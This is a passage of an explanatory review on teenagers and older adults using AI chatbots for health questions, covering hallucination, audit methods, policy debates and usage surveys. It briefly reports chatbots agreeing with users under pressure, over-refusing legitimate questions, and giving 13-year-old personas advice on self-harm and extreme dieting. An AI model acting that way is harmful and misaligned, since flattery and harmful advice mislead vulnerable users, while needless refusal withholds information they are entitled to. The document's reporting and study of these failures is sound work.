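# AI chatbots as health information sources for teenagers and older adults

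## Chatbots, age groups and the ways health answers are tested

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have asked chatbots many questions they once would have taken to a search engine, a pharmacist, a parent or a helpline. Teenagers and older adults ask them about sexual health, food and weight, and money, including health insurance. Companies built most of these chatbots for general use, not specifically for health advice or for either age group. Here, "teenager" means a person aged 13 to 17, and "older adult" means a person aged 65 or over. Many studies use different age ranges, often starting "older" at 50 or 60.

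### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. The company trains the model further so that its continuations read as helpful replies. This process does not involve looking up facts. Some products also retrieve passages from a search engine or a set of documents and add them to the user's question, or prompt, as more text for the model to continue.

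A chatbot's answer can be fluent and wrong because grammar and tone follow recurring patterns that a model learns almost perfectly, while many facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. A clinic's opening hours and a drug's price under a particular insurance plan are probably more like birthdays than like the widely repeated fact that condoms protect against HIV.

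Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Human feedback can cause a different problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

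Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models identical summaries of clinical trials and changed only the question, asking for instance whether a treatment was safe or dangerous. Another model judged whether each pair of answers drew the same conclusion from the trials. Answers to positive and negative versions of a question agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question, so the framing effect was real but small. More surprisingly, asking the same question twice gave conflicting conclusions almost a quarter of the time, though some of this may reflect the judge's own inconsistency. When a simulated user pushed in one direction over four turns, the gap widened, with 70.7% agreement between opposite framings and 78.4% in the baseline.

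Yun and colleagues found no difference between plain and technical language, but *MedRoundsQA* (2026) did. It used simulated patients whose clinical facts stayed fixed while their way of talking changed, and every model diagnosed markedly better when the patient's account was organised and medically precise. The results most likely differ because Yun's models were given the right documents, whereas the models in *MedRoundsQA* had to get the facts from the patient. A teenager typing in fragments is closer to the second situation.

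Earlier messages also affect a chatbot's answers, because it bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, took 238 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients, and asked five models the patients' questions in order. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first question and the third, and after one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. This may be because follow-up questions are harder. But in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the problems the same and spread the possible answers over several turns, and performance still fell by up to 30% on average across 17 models.

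Some products also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had stored about its users and found health-related disclosures in 41% of them, mostly background facts about the person's life. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyzed 15,555 health conversations collected from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored each conversation alone, then again with whatever the user had revealed earlier. About one in four conversations rated safe at first were rated unsafe for that user once the earlier information was included. Fasting tips, for example, carry little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. No clinician scored these conversations, and the figure measures risk, not injuries.

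### General-purpose, companion and purpose-built chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions on any subject. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and users may ask it health questions during what feels to them like a friendship. A purpose-built health chatbot is made for one health service or topic, and its makers have written its replies, given it special instructions or supplied it with documents.

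Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights*, distinguish rule-based chatbots, which follow a script and a decision tree, from AI-enabled ones, which interpret free text and compose a reply. Hybrids do some of both. Scripted chatbots give more consistent facts but handle unforeseen questions badly, while generative models can handle nearly any question but sometimes make things up. Purpose-built services for young people include Ask Roo and Layla's Got You in the United States and SnehAI in India, all on sexual health. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a spoken assistant for older adults that uses a health questionnaire from the first day and summaries of earlier sessions.

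General and health-specific chatbots can overlap, since a company can offer a health version of its general chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. Still, a parent can infer very little about what ChatGPT will say to their child from good results for a scripted contraception service.

### What makes each age group a special case

Teenagers are still growing, so advice that suits an adult can be wrong for them. For example, professional guidance generally accepts a well-planned vegan diet for adults, but for children and adolescents it stresses growth monitoring, supplements and professional supervision (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*).

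An accurate health answer may be useless to a teenager if it ignores their need for privacy and their dependence on adults for care. A teenager with a question about sex may want above all to keep it from their parents, who may share the computer, pay for the phone or open the insurer's letters. "See a doctor" is sound advice, but following it can require a lift, money, an insurance card and, depending on the country and the treatment, a parent's consent.

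Older adults more often have several illnesses and take several medicines at once. Ibuprofen, an ordinary painkiller for most people, raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, and a chatbot that hasn't been told about the warfarin can't warn about it. Financial mistakes are also harder to correct at this age. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, at 65. Those who sign up late for the part that covers doctors' visits, without other qualifying cover, usually pay a higher premium for as long as they keep it. Choices about when and how to draw a pension can be just as hard to undo.

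Digital skill varies so much among older adults that an average may describe neither a 75-year-old who wrote software for a living nor one who needs a grandchild to open the app. Research that recruits online tends to miss people who need that kind of help. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the top age band starts at 36 and contains 36 people in India and 21 in Pakistan.

### Surveys, audits, persona tests and trials

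A survey with a representative sample can estimate how common a habit is. Its accuracy depends on respondents' memory and candour, which is a problem when teenagers are asked about sex. It also cannot establish whether the answers people received from chatbots were right.

Researchers mostly test chatbots' health answers with audits, in which they send prepared questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical audit, covering a common vaginal condition. The team cut 158 candidate questions to 61 and put each one once to five chatbots in July 2026, opening a new conversation every time and switching off memory where they could. Five senior gynaecologists then graded the 305 answers against a framework prepared in advance and judged 31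 (10.2%) unsafe or potentially unsafe.

An audit like this is cheap and quick, and it puts every product through the same questions. The controls that make it fair also remove much of what affects answers in real life, including the user's own wording, follow-up questions and history. Asking each question only once is another weakness, because the same question often gets different answers, and Miao and colleagues say that their results do not establish a stable ranking. The audit also doesn't include people reading the answers, and models do worse when members of the public type the questions.

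A persona test is an audit in which the researcher poses as a particular kind of user, for instance by opening an account as a 13-year-old or mentioning school in the prompt. It is the most direct way to find out whether a product treats a child differently from an adult. The imitation is imperfect, because the prompts reflect an adult's idea of how a 13-year-old writes and a new account lacks the history a real teenager's would have.

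Only a randomised trial with real users can show that a chatbot changed what people know or do. Researchers randomly assign participants to the chatbot or to a comparator, such as a leaflet, a search engine or a nurse. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* reports such a trial with kidney patients. The chatbot drew on supplied documents, and the trial compared the groups' knowledge and confidence in managing the disease after four weeks. Trials are slow and expensive, though. The models compared in the first phase of the kidney study came out in 2024, and several generations have followed. Trials with minors also raise questions of consent, especially if the teenager is hiding the subject from a parent.

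### What graders mean by a good answer

For years, researchers often graded chatbots' health answers without an external standard. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies published by October 2023. In 65% of them, the investigators relied on their own opinion with no reference source, and only 15% used clinical guidelines. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, responded with a checklist of what such studies should disclose, including the model version, the exact prompts, the dates and the standard for success. Newer audits, including Miao's and Zhou's, follow it.

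An answer is *accurate* if its statements are true and fit the question, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing the reader needs. Some graders count completeness as part of accuracy, as Miao and colleagues do in their five-point accuracy scale, which makes scores hard to compare across studies. When graded separately, the two can differ. *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, a review that pooled several audits of questions about hip surgery, reported accuracy above 88% but more variable completeness. A checklist measures completeness more strictly. Miao's graders gave each expected element 2 points if the answer covered it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all, then divided the total by the maximum.

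*Safety* concerns whether an answer could plausibly lead to harm or delay care. The classic failure is under-triage, or advising slower or lesser care than the case requires. Over-refusal, or declining a legitimate question because it looks unsafe, can also do harm, but an audit that marks only dangerous statements will miss it. An accurate answer can still be unsafe. In *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, an audit about heart attacks, graders rated none of ChatGPT's 25 answers "incorrect" but two "potentially harmful". Zhou and colleagues explain how this can happen with an answer about vegan diets, which may get the general facts right but fail to say that numbness or tingling needs prompt attention.

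*Readability* comes from a formula. The most common, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is

0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

and the result stands for a year of American schooling. Guidance for patient materials usually aims at grades six to eight. In Zhou's audit, ChatGPT's answers averaged 12.5 and Gemini's 10.0. These scores are rougher than the decimals suggest. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, an audit about heart failure, got a different ranking of the chatbots when it switched to another online calculator. The formula also counts only lengths, so it cannot tell whether anybody understood.

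In an invented example for comparing the measures, a 16-year-old on the combined contraceptive pill tells a chatbot that she missed a pill yesterday and asks what to do. The chatbot replies, "Take the missed pill as soon as you remember, even if that means two pills in one day. Then carry on as usual. You do not need extra protection."

A gynaecologist marks this answer correct, and it is correct for one missed combined pill. A second reviewer scores it against a six-item guideline checklist. The answer fully covers three items: take the pill now, continue the pack, and no condoms needed this time. It leaves out the stricter rule for progestogen-only pills, the need for condoms for seven days after two or more missed pills, and when to ask about emergency contraception. It scores 6 points out of 12, or 50%. With 29 words, 3 sentences and 38 syllables, the answer has a readability grade level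 of 3.6.

The girl concludes that missed pills don't matter as long as you catch up. The next month she forgets three in a row, takes them all at once and doesn't use a condom. Neither grader could have recorded this, because it happened after the chatbot answered. Only a study that follows real users could find it.

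## Three views on whether these groups should use chatbots for health questions

Very few studies follow real users long enough to catch a mistake like the one about the missed pills, so people who argue about chatbots and health rely mostly on audits, clinical experience and principle. Their views fall into three rough categories. The access view is that chatbots reach people nobody else reaches. The restriction view is that a product that fails basic safety tests should not give minors sensitive advice. The design view is that the same product can help or harm, and that companies should fit its answers, referrals and warnings to the user's age. Several of the people and organisations below hold parts of two views.

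### The access view

Sex educators were arguing for chatbots well before ChatGPT. When Planned Parenthood (2019) launched Roo, a sexual health chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, its president, Leana Wen, said that many young people are embarrassed to ask about sexual health and often go online to ask anonymously. Gene Liebel, whose firm Work & Co helped build Roo, added that many of them get too little sex education elsewhere. If teenagers are going to ask online anyway, this argument only requires a chatbot to give them decent answers, not to be as good as a nurse.

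The need is greater for some teenagers than for others. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (2026), by researchers at Northwestern University and Planned Parenthood, notes that sex education in American schools overwhelmingly covers heterosexual, cisgender experience, so many LGBTQ+ teenagers look online for what it leaves out. Uzoma and colleagues make the same case for places where stigma is strong and clinics are few. A chatbot can take follow-up questions, which a leaflet can't, and it can direct someone to a testing service after the clinic has closed. They want chatbots to work alongside such services, not replace them.

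The case for Roo does not automatically apply to ChatGPT, because Planned Parenthood's staff wrote all of Roo's replies, and if none fits, Roo says so and offers a live chat with a human educator. Still, some researchers make the access argument for general-purpose chatbots. *AI chatbots as 'pocket doctors'*, a paper about young women in Lebanon, describes ChatGPT and Gemini as offering a confidential, judgment-free place for sensitive questions.

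Asking a chatbot can keep a health question private from a parent, or from a receptionist who knows the family, but not necessarily from the company that runs the chatbot. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026), in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, point out that some platforms have decided to use chatbot conversations for targeted advertising, and Uzoma and colleagues concede that many health apps lack a transparent privacy policy. A girl hiding a pregnancy scare from her father may not care about advertisers at the time.

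Digital rights groups base their argument on autonomy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require companies to verify every user's age and bar under-18s from AI companions. The EFF objects that the bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, and that its definition of a companion is broad enough to cover ChatGPT. It argues that companies facing large fines would probably block minors from ordinary chatbots too, and that teenagers would lose a place to get answers "free from shame or stigma".

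The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objects to the bill for a different reason. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), it argues that the bill cuts parents out. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Involving parents is hard to reconcile with the sex educators' case, since the teenagers they have in mind often want to ask a chatbot because their parents won't know.

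Some teenagers themselves argue against a ban. A 16-year-old boy told Hopelab, a US organisation that works on young people's mental health, that a complete ban "just gets rid of all of the positives".

### The restriction view

Campaigners for restriction base their case on how chatbots behave. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) and got advice from ChatGPT on self-harm, extreme dieting and hiding drunkenness at school. CCDH wants OpenAI to enforce its own rules, build in protections from the start and set meaningful age restrictions. It also wants regulators to require transparency reports and risk assessments that independent experts can audit.

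On this view, telling teenagers to be careful is not enough because they are poorly equipped to notice when they need to be. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, argues that a teenager who sees a chatbot explain homework well will trust it just as much on depression. The chatbot's warm tone can then feel like help while delaying real help. The chatbot also tends to keep the conversation going, although a distressed teenager needs to be passed quickly to a person. Radesky and colleagues add that young people who feel attached to a technology are more likely to follow its advice.

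Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists who worked with it conclude that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. The organisation goes further on companion chatbots. Its founder, James Steyer, said in a statement that "social AI companions are not safe for kids" (Axios, *Mixed messages on AI for teens*, 2025). The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry also tells parents to seriously consider restricting or removing access to companions (*AI Chatbots*, 2026).

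The Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention charity, offers the fullest legal argument. In *Tech Companies and Policymakers Must Safeguard Youth Mental Health in AI Technologies*, it says that children "are not miniature adults" and that the law has long protected them from child labour and tobacco marketing. It would ban AI companions for minors except under strict clinical supervision, and would require all AI platforms to verify age so that none could interact with minors without appropriate consent or oversight. It also concedes that age alone is not a reliable marker of readiness, which is a difficulty for rules that stop applying at 18.

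In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the charity also compares AI companies with drug companies, which must meet strict safety and reporting standards. The comparison is good, but it doesn't only support restriction, because drug regulators weigh benefits against harms and approve plenty of medicines with nasty side effects.

The strictest prohibitions here cover companions and emotional support. Common Sense Media considers homework help generally acceptable, and CCDH gives parents tips for helping teenagers use AI safely. To extend these prohibitions to questions about contraception or nutrition, a campaigner has to show that chatbots fail in the same way on those subjects. CCDH's dieting example is some evidence that they do. There is little mention of money.

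Sexual health is the most awkward case. Radesky and colleagues want "a zero benchmark for sexual or sensual content" in social AI that minors use, and they define social AI so broadly that a search chatbot that opens with "Sure thing!" would count. They are writing about grooming and sexual role-play, and they don't say whether the benchmark covers sex education. A cautious company could easily take it as a reason to drop contraception advice.

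The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) is less categorical. Its *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* tells doctors that "avoid all chatbots" is probably unrealistic advice, because search engines, social media and games now have chatbots built in. It treats companion chatbots as a separate and more worrying product. It also suggests that families remind teenagers that they don't have to tell a chatbot the truth or share everything, which is sensible for privacy but a poor approach when they want health advice.

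### The design view

Some researchers think chatbots can both help and harm teenagers, and nutrition is one example. Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) write in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* that a chatbot can be an accessible source of reliable health information but can also suggest a restrictive diet to a teenager struggling with body image. They want developers to improve the training data and filter out misinformation. However, better data alone would not enable a chatbot to identify who is asking.

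Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, posed as teenagers in crisis and found that the chatbots' answers were often inadequate, especially those from companion chatbots. They call for guardrails on high-risk messages and for more regulation, balanced against users' privacy and autonomy, but they also see "novel opportunities" to support adolescents. Brewster accepts much of the argument about access. In the Science News article *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster says that good mental health care is hard to get and that it is no coincidence people are turning to chatbots.

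Giovanelli and Roundfield (2025) come close to the restriction view in *Artificial Agents and Genuine Risk*, a commentary on Brewster's study. According to Scimex's press summary, *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*, they consider current systems nowhere near ready for teenagers to use safely. Giovanelli also told Science News that teenagers find a chatbot more appealing than confessing to "mom and dad" or to a therapist four decades older.

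An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, built a program on the idea that a chatbot fails a teenager when it refuses to answer. A teenager who gets "I cannot answer that" may stop looking for help, and heavy restriction may make the forbidden subject more attractive. A small classifier sorts the teenager's message into one of five areas: sexual topics and boundaries, abusive language, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use. The program checks the chatbot's draft reply before the user sees it. If the draft is neither unsafe nor a refusal, the user gets it unchanged. Otherwise a model rewrites it, following one set of rules on what to remove and another on what to add. For sexual topics, the model removes explicit descriptions and anything that makes coercion seem normal, and adds encouragement to set boundaries and, where appropriate, to talk to a trusted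 adult.

Someone still has to decide what suits a given age. Instructions for putting on a condom are fairly explicit, and the trusted adult may be the person a teenager is avoiding. None of the five areas is about food or money. The checks also don't cover answers that are merely wrong or incomplete, so the reply about the missed pill would probably have passed. An and colleagues have not yet tried the program with real teenagers.

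The three camps agree more than they appear to. EFF wants better safeguards. The Jed Foundation criticises platforms for shutting out users in distress, which is very close to An's complaint about refusals, and in *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* it calls the answers CCDH received "a design failure". The camps disagree more sharply about what should happen while the products are still flawed. Restriction campaigners would keep minors away from the riskiest products until companies make them safe, whereas defenders of access would leave those products available while companies fix them. Supporters of redesign say less about this interim period, which is a gap in their position because teenagers will keep asking health questions in the meantime.

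### How the argument changes with age

Age matters even among minors. The AAP thinks early adolescents may be more vulnerable to the design of AI companions because they are still working out who they are. Older teenagers can also feel insulted by a rule that makes sense for a 13-year-old.

Most of the case for restriction does not apply to people aged 18 and over. Adults are entitled to seek poor advice and follow it, and none of these organisations proposes barring older adults from chatbots. Some older adults have dementia, but doctors and courts assess each person's capacity to make decisions rather than inferring it from age. The Jed Foundation says chatbots should never simulate friendship, romance or therapy for users of any age. A widower who enjoys talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings might reasonably object that this should be his choice.

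For older adults, the argument is about warnings, usability and keeping human help available. The organisations above wrote mainly about young people, so applying their reasoning to someone of 75 takes some guesswork. Common Sense Media wants chatbots to state clearly and repeatedly that they are not professionals, and an adult can read such a notice and decide what to do. A specific warning would probably be more useful, such as asking about other medicines before giving any advice on painkillers.

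Chatbots can improve access to health information only for people who are able to use them. Uzoma and colleagues warn that uneven access to smartphones, the internet and digital skills can widen existing gaps in health information. Age checks could add another obstacle. EFF notes that the GUARD Act would make all users prove their age, and that many people have no current identity document. An older adult whose driver's license has lapsed could lose access because of a rule meant for children.

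Human help matters because the right to use a chatbot is worth less without an alternative. An insurer that closes its phone line after launching a chatbot has made the choice for its customers. Some young people have a similar complaint, and told Hopelab that they wanted more say over whether to use AI at all.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a parent is entitled to know, and no study will settle it. The rest depends on questions that research can answer, at least in principle:

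1. How many teenagers and older adults ask chatbots about health, and what do they do with the answers? The access view is strongest if these people would otherwise have asked nobody, and much weaker if the chatbot is replacing a parent or a doctor.
2. Are the answers on sexual health accurate, including those from general-purpose chatbots?
3. Are the answers on food and weight accurate, and are they safe for the particular person asking?
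4. Are the answers on money and health insurance accurate? The three camps have said little about this, although a wrong enrolment date can cost an older adult money for life.
5. How often do chatbots miss danger or cause harm? Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told Science News that it would help to know whether the average teenager is at risk or the upsetting examples are "extreme exceptions".
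6. Are chatbots better or worse than search engines and human helplines? A mediocre answer at midnight may beat a three-week wait, but not a nurse who picks up the phone.
7. Do age limits and teenage settings protect minors without cutting off ordinary health information? If teenagers can easily get round the checks, the restriction view loses its main tool. If the settings block questions about contraception, the design view has failed by its own standard.

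## How many teenagers and older adults ask, and what they do with the answers

About a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health questions, but only about one in six adults aged 65 and over do. No comparable figure exists for teenagers. Researchers have mostly measured teenagers' use of chatbots for mental health. Those estimates range from under 3% to 25%, largely because the surveys asked different questions.

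### Adults

Three surveys since late 2025 used random samples of American adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on one by the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) reports on one by KFF, a health policy research group. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports on one that West Health, a non-profit, ran with the polling company Gallup.

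| Survey | Dates | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Turning to a chatbot for health information in the past year | 32% |
| West Health | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Using an AI tool or chatbot for physical or mental health information or advice | 25% |

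West Health's lower figure may partly reflect its earlier date, since use is still growing. AARP, the US organisation for people over 50, describes the same trend among older adults in *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice* (2026).

Kikuchi and colleagues give the clearest breakdown by age: 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, as did 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those aged 65 and over. Because the share roughly halves at 65, a study that counts everyone aged 50 and over as "older" combines two groups with quite different rates of use. The age gap is proportionally wider for mental health. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had asked a chatbot about it in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

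### Why one survey found 63% among people over 50

In *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over and found that 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once. Of the full sample, 17% did so often, 27% sometimes, and 19% only once or twice. Without that last group, the share is 44%, still well above Pew's 32% for people aged 50 to 64.

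The recruitment method probably explains most of the difference. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and anyone who does that is comfortable online. In this sample, 93% used the internet more than once a day and 70% had a university degree. The participants were also young for a study of older adults, with an average age of 58 and only 42 people aged 70 or over.

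Recruiting a survey panel online can greatly overstate how many older adults ask chatbots about health. Suppose one in five 75-year-olds is at ease online, and 60% of them ask ChatGPT about health, compared with 5% of everyone else. The true rate for the age group is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, but a panel recruited only from the first group would give an estimate of 60%. Balancing the sample by sex and race, as Reading Turchioe and colleagues tried to do, doesn't remove this bias, because the people who sign up are still the confident internet users of each sex and race. Pollsters reduce the problem by picking people at random and then finding a way to reach them. Gallup, for example, mails a paper questionnaire to panel members who lack regular internet access.

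Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Among participants with inadequate health literacy, 79% had used ChatGPT for medical information, compared with 60% of the rest. After adjustment for age, education, race and other factors, their odds of using it were 2.36 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 4.52). Odds are users divided by non-users, so this does not mean they were 2.36 times as likely to use it. The interval is wide partly because only 23 people with inadequate literacy had never used ChatGPT this way. The share of participants with adequate health literacy is given as 71% in the paper's text, but the counts in its table work out at about 80%.

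People with graduate degrees also had higher odds of use, 2.57 times those of people with a high school education or less. The most likely users therefore seem to include both highly educated people and people who struggle with medical information. If this holds beyond Prolific, some of the people least able to spot a wrong answer are among the most likely to ask chatbots about health. It may not, because people with poor health literacy who take paid online surveys are unusual, and many older adults with the same difficulty never go online.

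### Teenagers

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 12% had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 57% had used them to search for information. The report does not list health as a separate use, so teenagers who asked about acne or contraception would be included in the 57%.

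In November and December 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*). The lab asked how often they used chatbots "to get personal advice" on physical health, mental health and several other subjects. At least 30% of the American and Brazilian teenagers answered "often" or "almost always" for topics such as health and college planning. In France, only 10% to 15% did so for any topic.

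These percentages cover only teenagers who already use chatbots, because the study excluded everyone else. An earlier Pew survey found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, so 30% of that group would be about 19% of all American teenagers. Even this rough figure is probably too high, because Bickham and colleagues recruited through survey companies whose members, like Prolific's, sign up for paid surveys. Google sponsored the study, and Bickham has done paid consulting for the company.

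The most careful American estimate is for mental health. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel. Of the 1,727 invited in November 2025, 1,009 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever used any of several named chatbots, and then asked users whether they had ever sought mental health advice from one when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% of all respondents had done so. In the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording, the figure was 13.1%.

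### From 19.2% in America to 2.7% in England

Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample than McBain in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. Of 24,132 students in English secondary schools and colleges, 662 (2.7%) said they had used AI platforms for mental health support in the past year, about a seventh of McBain's figure.

Age accounts for part of the gap. In McBain's unweighted counts, 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 25% of those aged 18 to 21. More than half of the English students were in the school years for ages 11 to 14, and hardly any were over 18. If the American sample had the same age mix as the English one, its overall rate would be about 14%.

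The timing of the surveys also affects the comparison. The English students answered between February and May 2025. Okechukwu and colleagues date McBain's previous survey, which found 13.1%, to February and March 2025, although McBain and colleagues call it a 2024 survey. If use grew at the same rate among younger teenagers, the expected English figure falls from 14% to about 9%.

Unusual reluctance among teenagers in England is unlikely to explain the rest, because the Youth Endowment Fund found that 25% of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had used chatbots for mental health advice and support, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Local differences could play some part, because most of the schools in the larger survey were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool.

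That leaves a gap of more than threefold, most likely because the questions were worded differently. McBain's survey asked about chatbots, while the English one asked about access to mental health support and listed AI platforms among options ranging from informational websites to specialist services. A 14-year-old who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would say yes in McBain's survey, but might not think of this as having accessed mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues say their approach may have given a more conservative estimate. McBain also asked about use at any time, rather than in the past year, but this probably didn't add many people because ChatGPT had been available for little over two years.

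Both figures can be right because they measure different things. About 16% of the 12- to 17-year-olds in McBain's study had at some point turned to a chatbot when in a bad mood, while a much smaller share of English students saw one as a source of support. Pew's 12% falls between the two.

Surveys of adults vary just as much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of how many AI users turn to it for mental health support ranged from 3% to 70%. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that a quarter of 2,020 students at the university said they had done so in the previous six months, rising to more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. If struggling students were more likely to answer the survey, a quarter is too high for the university as a whole.

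### Sexual health, food and money

None of these surveys reports how many teenagers or older adults ask chatbots about sexual health. The Digital Wellness Lab questionnaire has no separate item for it, so a question about contraception could fall under "physical health" or "relationships", which includes dating. Campaigners therefore don't know how many teenagers ask chatbots about sex when they argue about whether teenagers should. The gap is understandable because surveys of minors often need a parent's permission, and many parents would object to a question about sexual health.

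There is slightly more data on questions about food. Among adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, West Health found that 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms, the two most common subjects. But the 59% figure does not separate food from exercise or older adults from younger ones. Teenagers' questions about dieting could fall under "physical health" or "lifestyle", and no figure counts them separately.

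These surveys cover general health and mental health reasonably well, but they include no usage figures on medical bills or health insurance for either age group. The two groups probably differ most on those subjects. The nearest substitutes are the surveys on financial advice discussed later.

### Why people ask a chatbot

Most adults who ask AI health questions do so partly because it's quick. KFF found that 65% of users gave quick information or support as a major reason, and 71% of the recent users West Health surveyed wanted answers quickly. Curiosity about what AI would say was nearly as common, at 67%.

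Cost and access matter to a minority of users. In KFF's survey, 19% of users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a health professional, and 18% that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, these shares were 29% and 38%. In West Health's survey, 27% of recent users said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't. The share who said they couldn't pay was 32% among users earning under $24,000 a year and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

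This partly supports the access view. Poorer users are more likely to turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, but fewer poor people use chatbots for health in the first place. In Pew's survey, 28% of lower-income adults did so, compared with 48% of upper-income adults, as did 23% of people with a high school education or less, compared with 44% of college graduates. For now, chatbots mostly reach people who already have other ways to get health information. Older Americans may have less reason to cite cost, since most have Medicare, but these surveys don't report that reason separately for people over 65.

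Embarrassment is harder to measure. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of all adults, or just over half of users, used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. In KFF's survey, 36% of users said a major reason was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. Only 18% of West Health's recent users said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. Most of the variation is probably due to the wording, because many people would rather not discuss a problem like haemorrhoids but would if they had to. The sex educators' argument is about people who wouldn't discuss such problems at all, so West Health's figure is probably the most relevant, although it covers adults and all health topics.

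### Trust, privacy and telling someone

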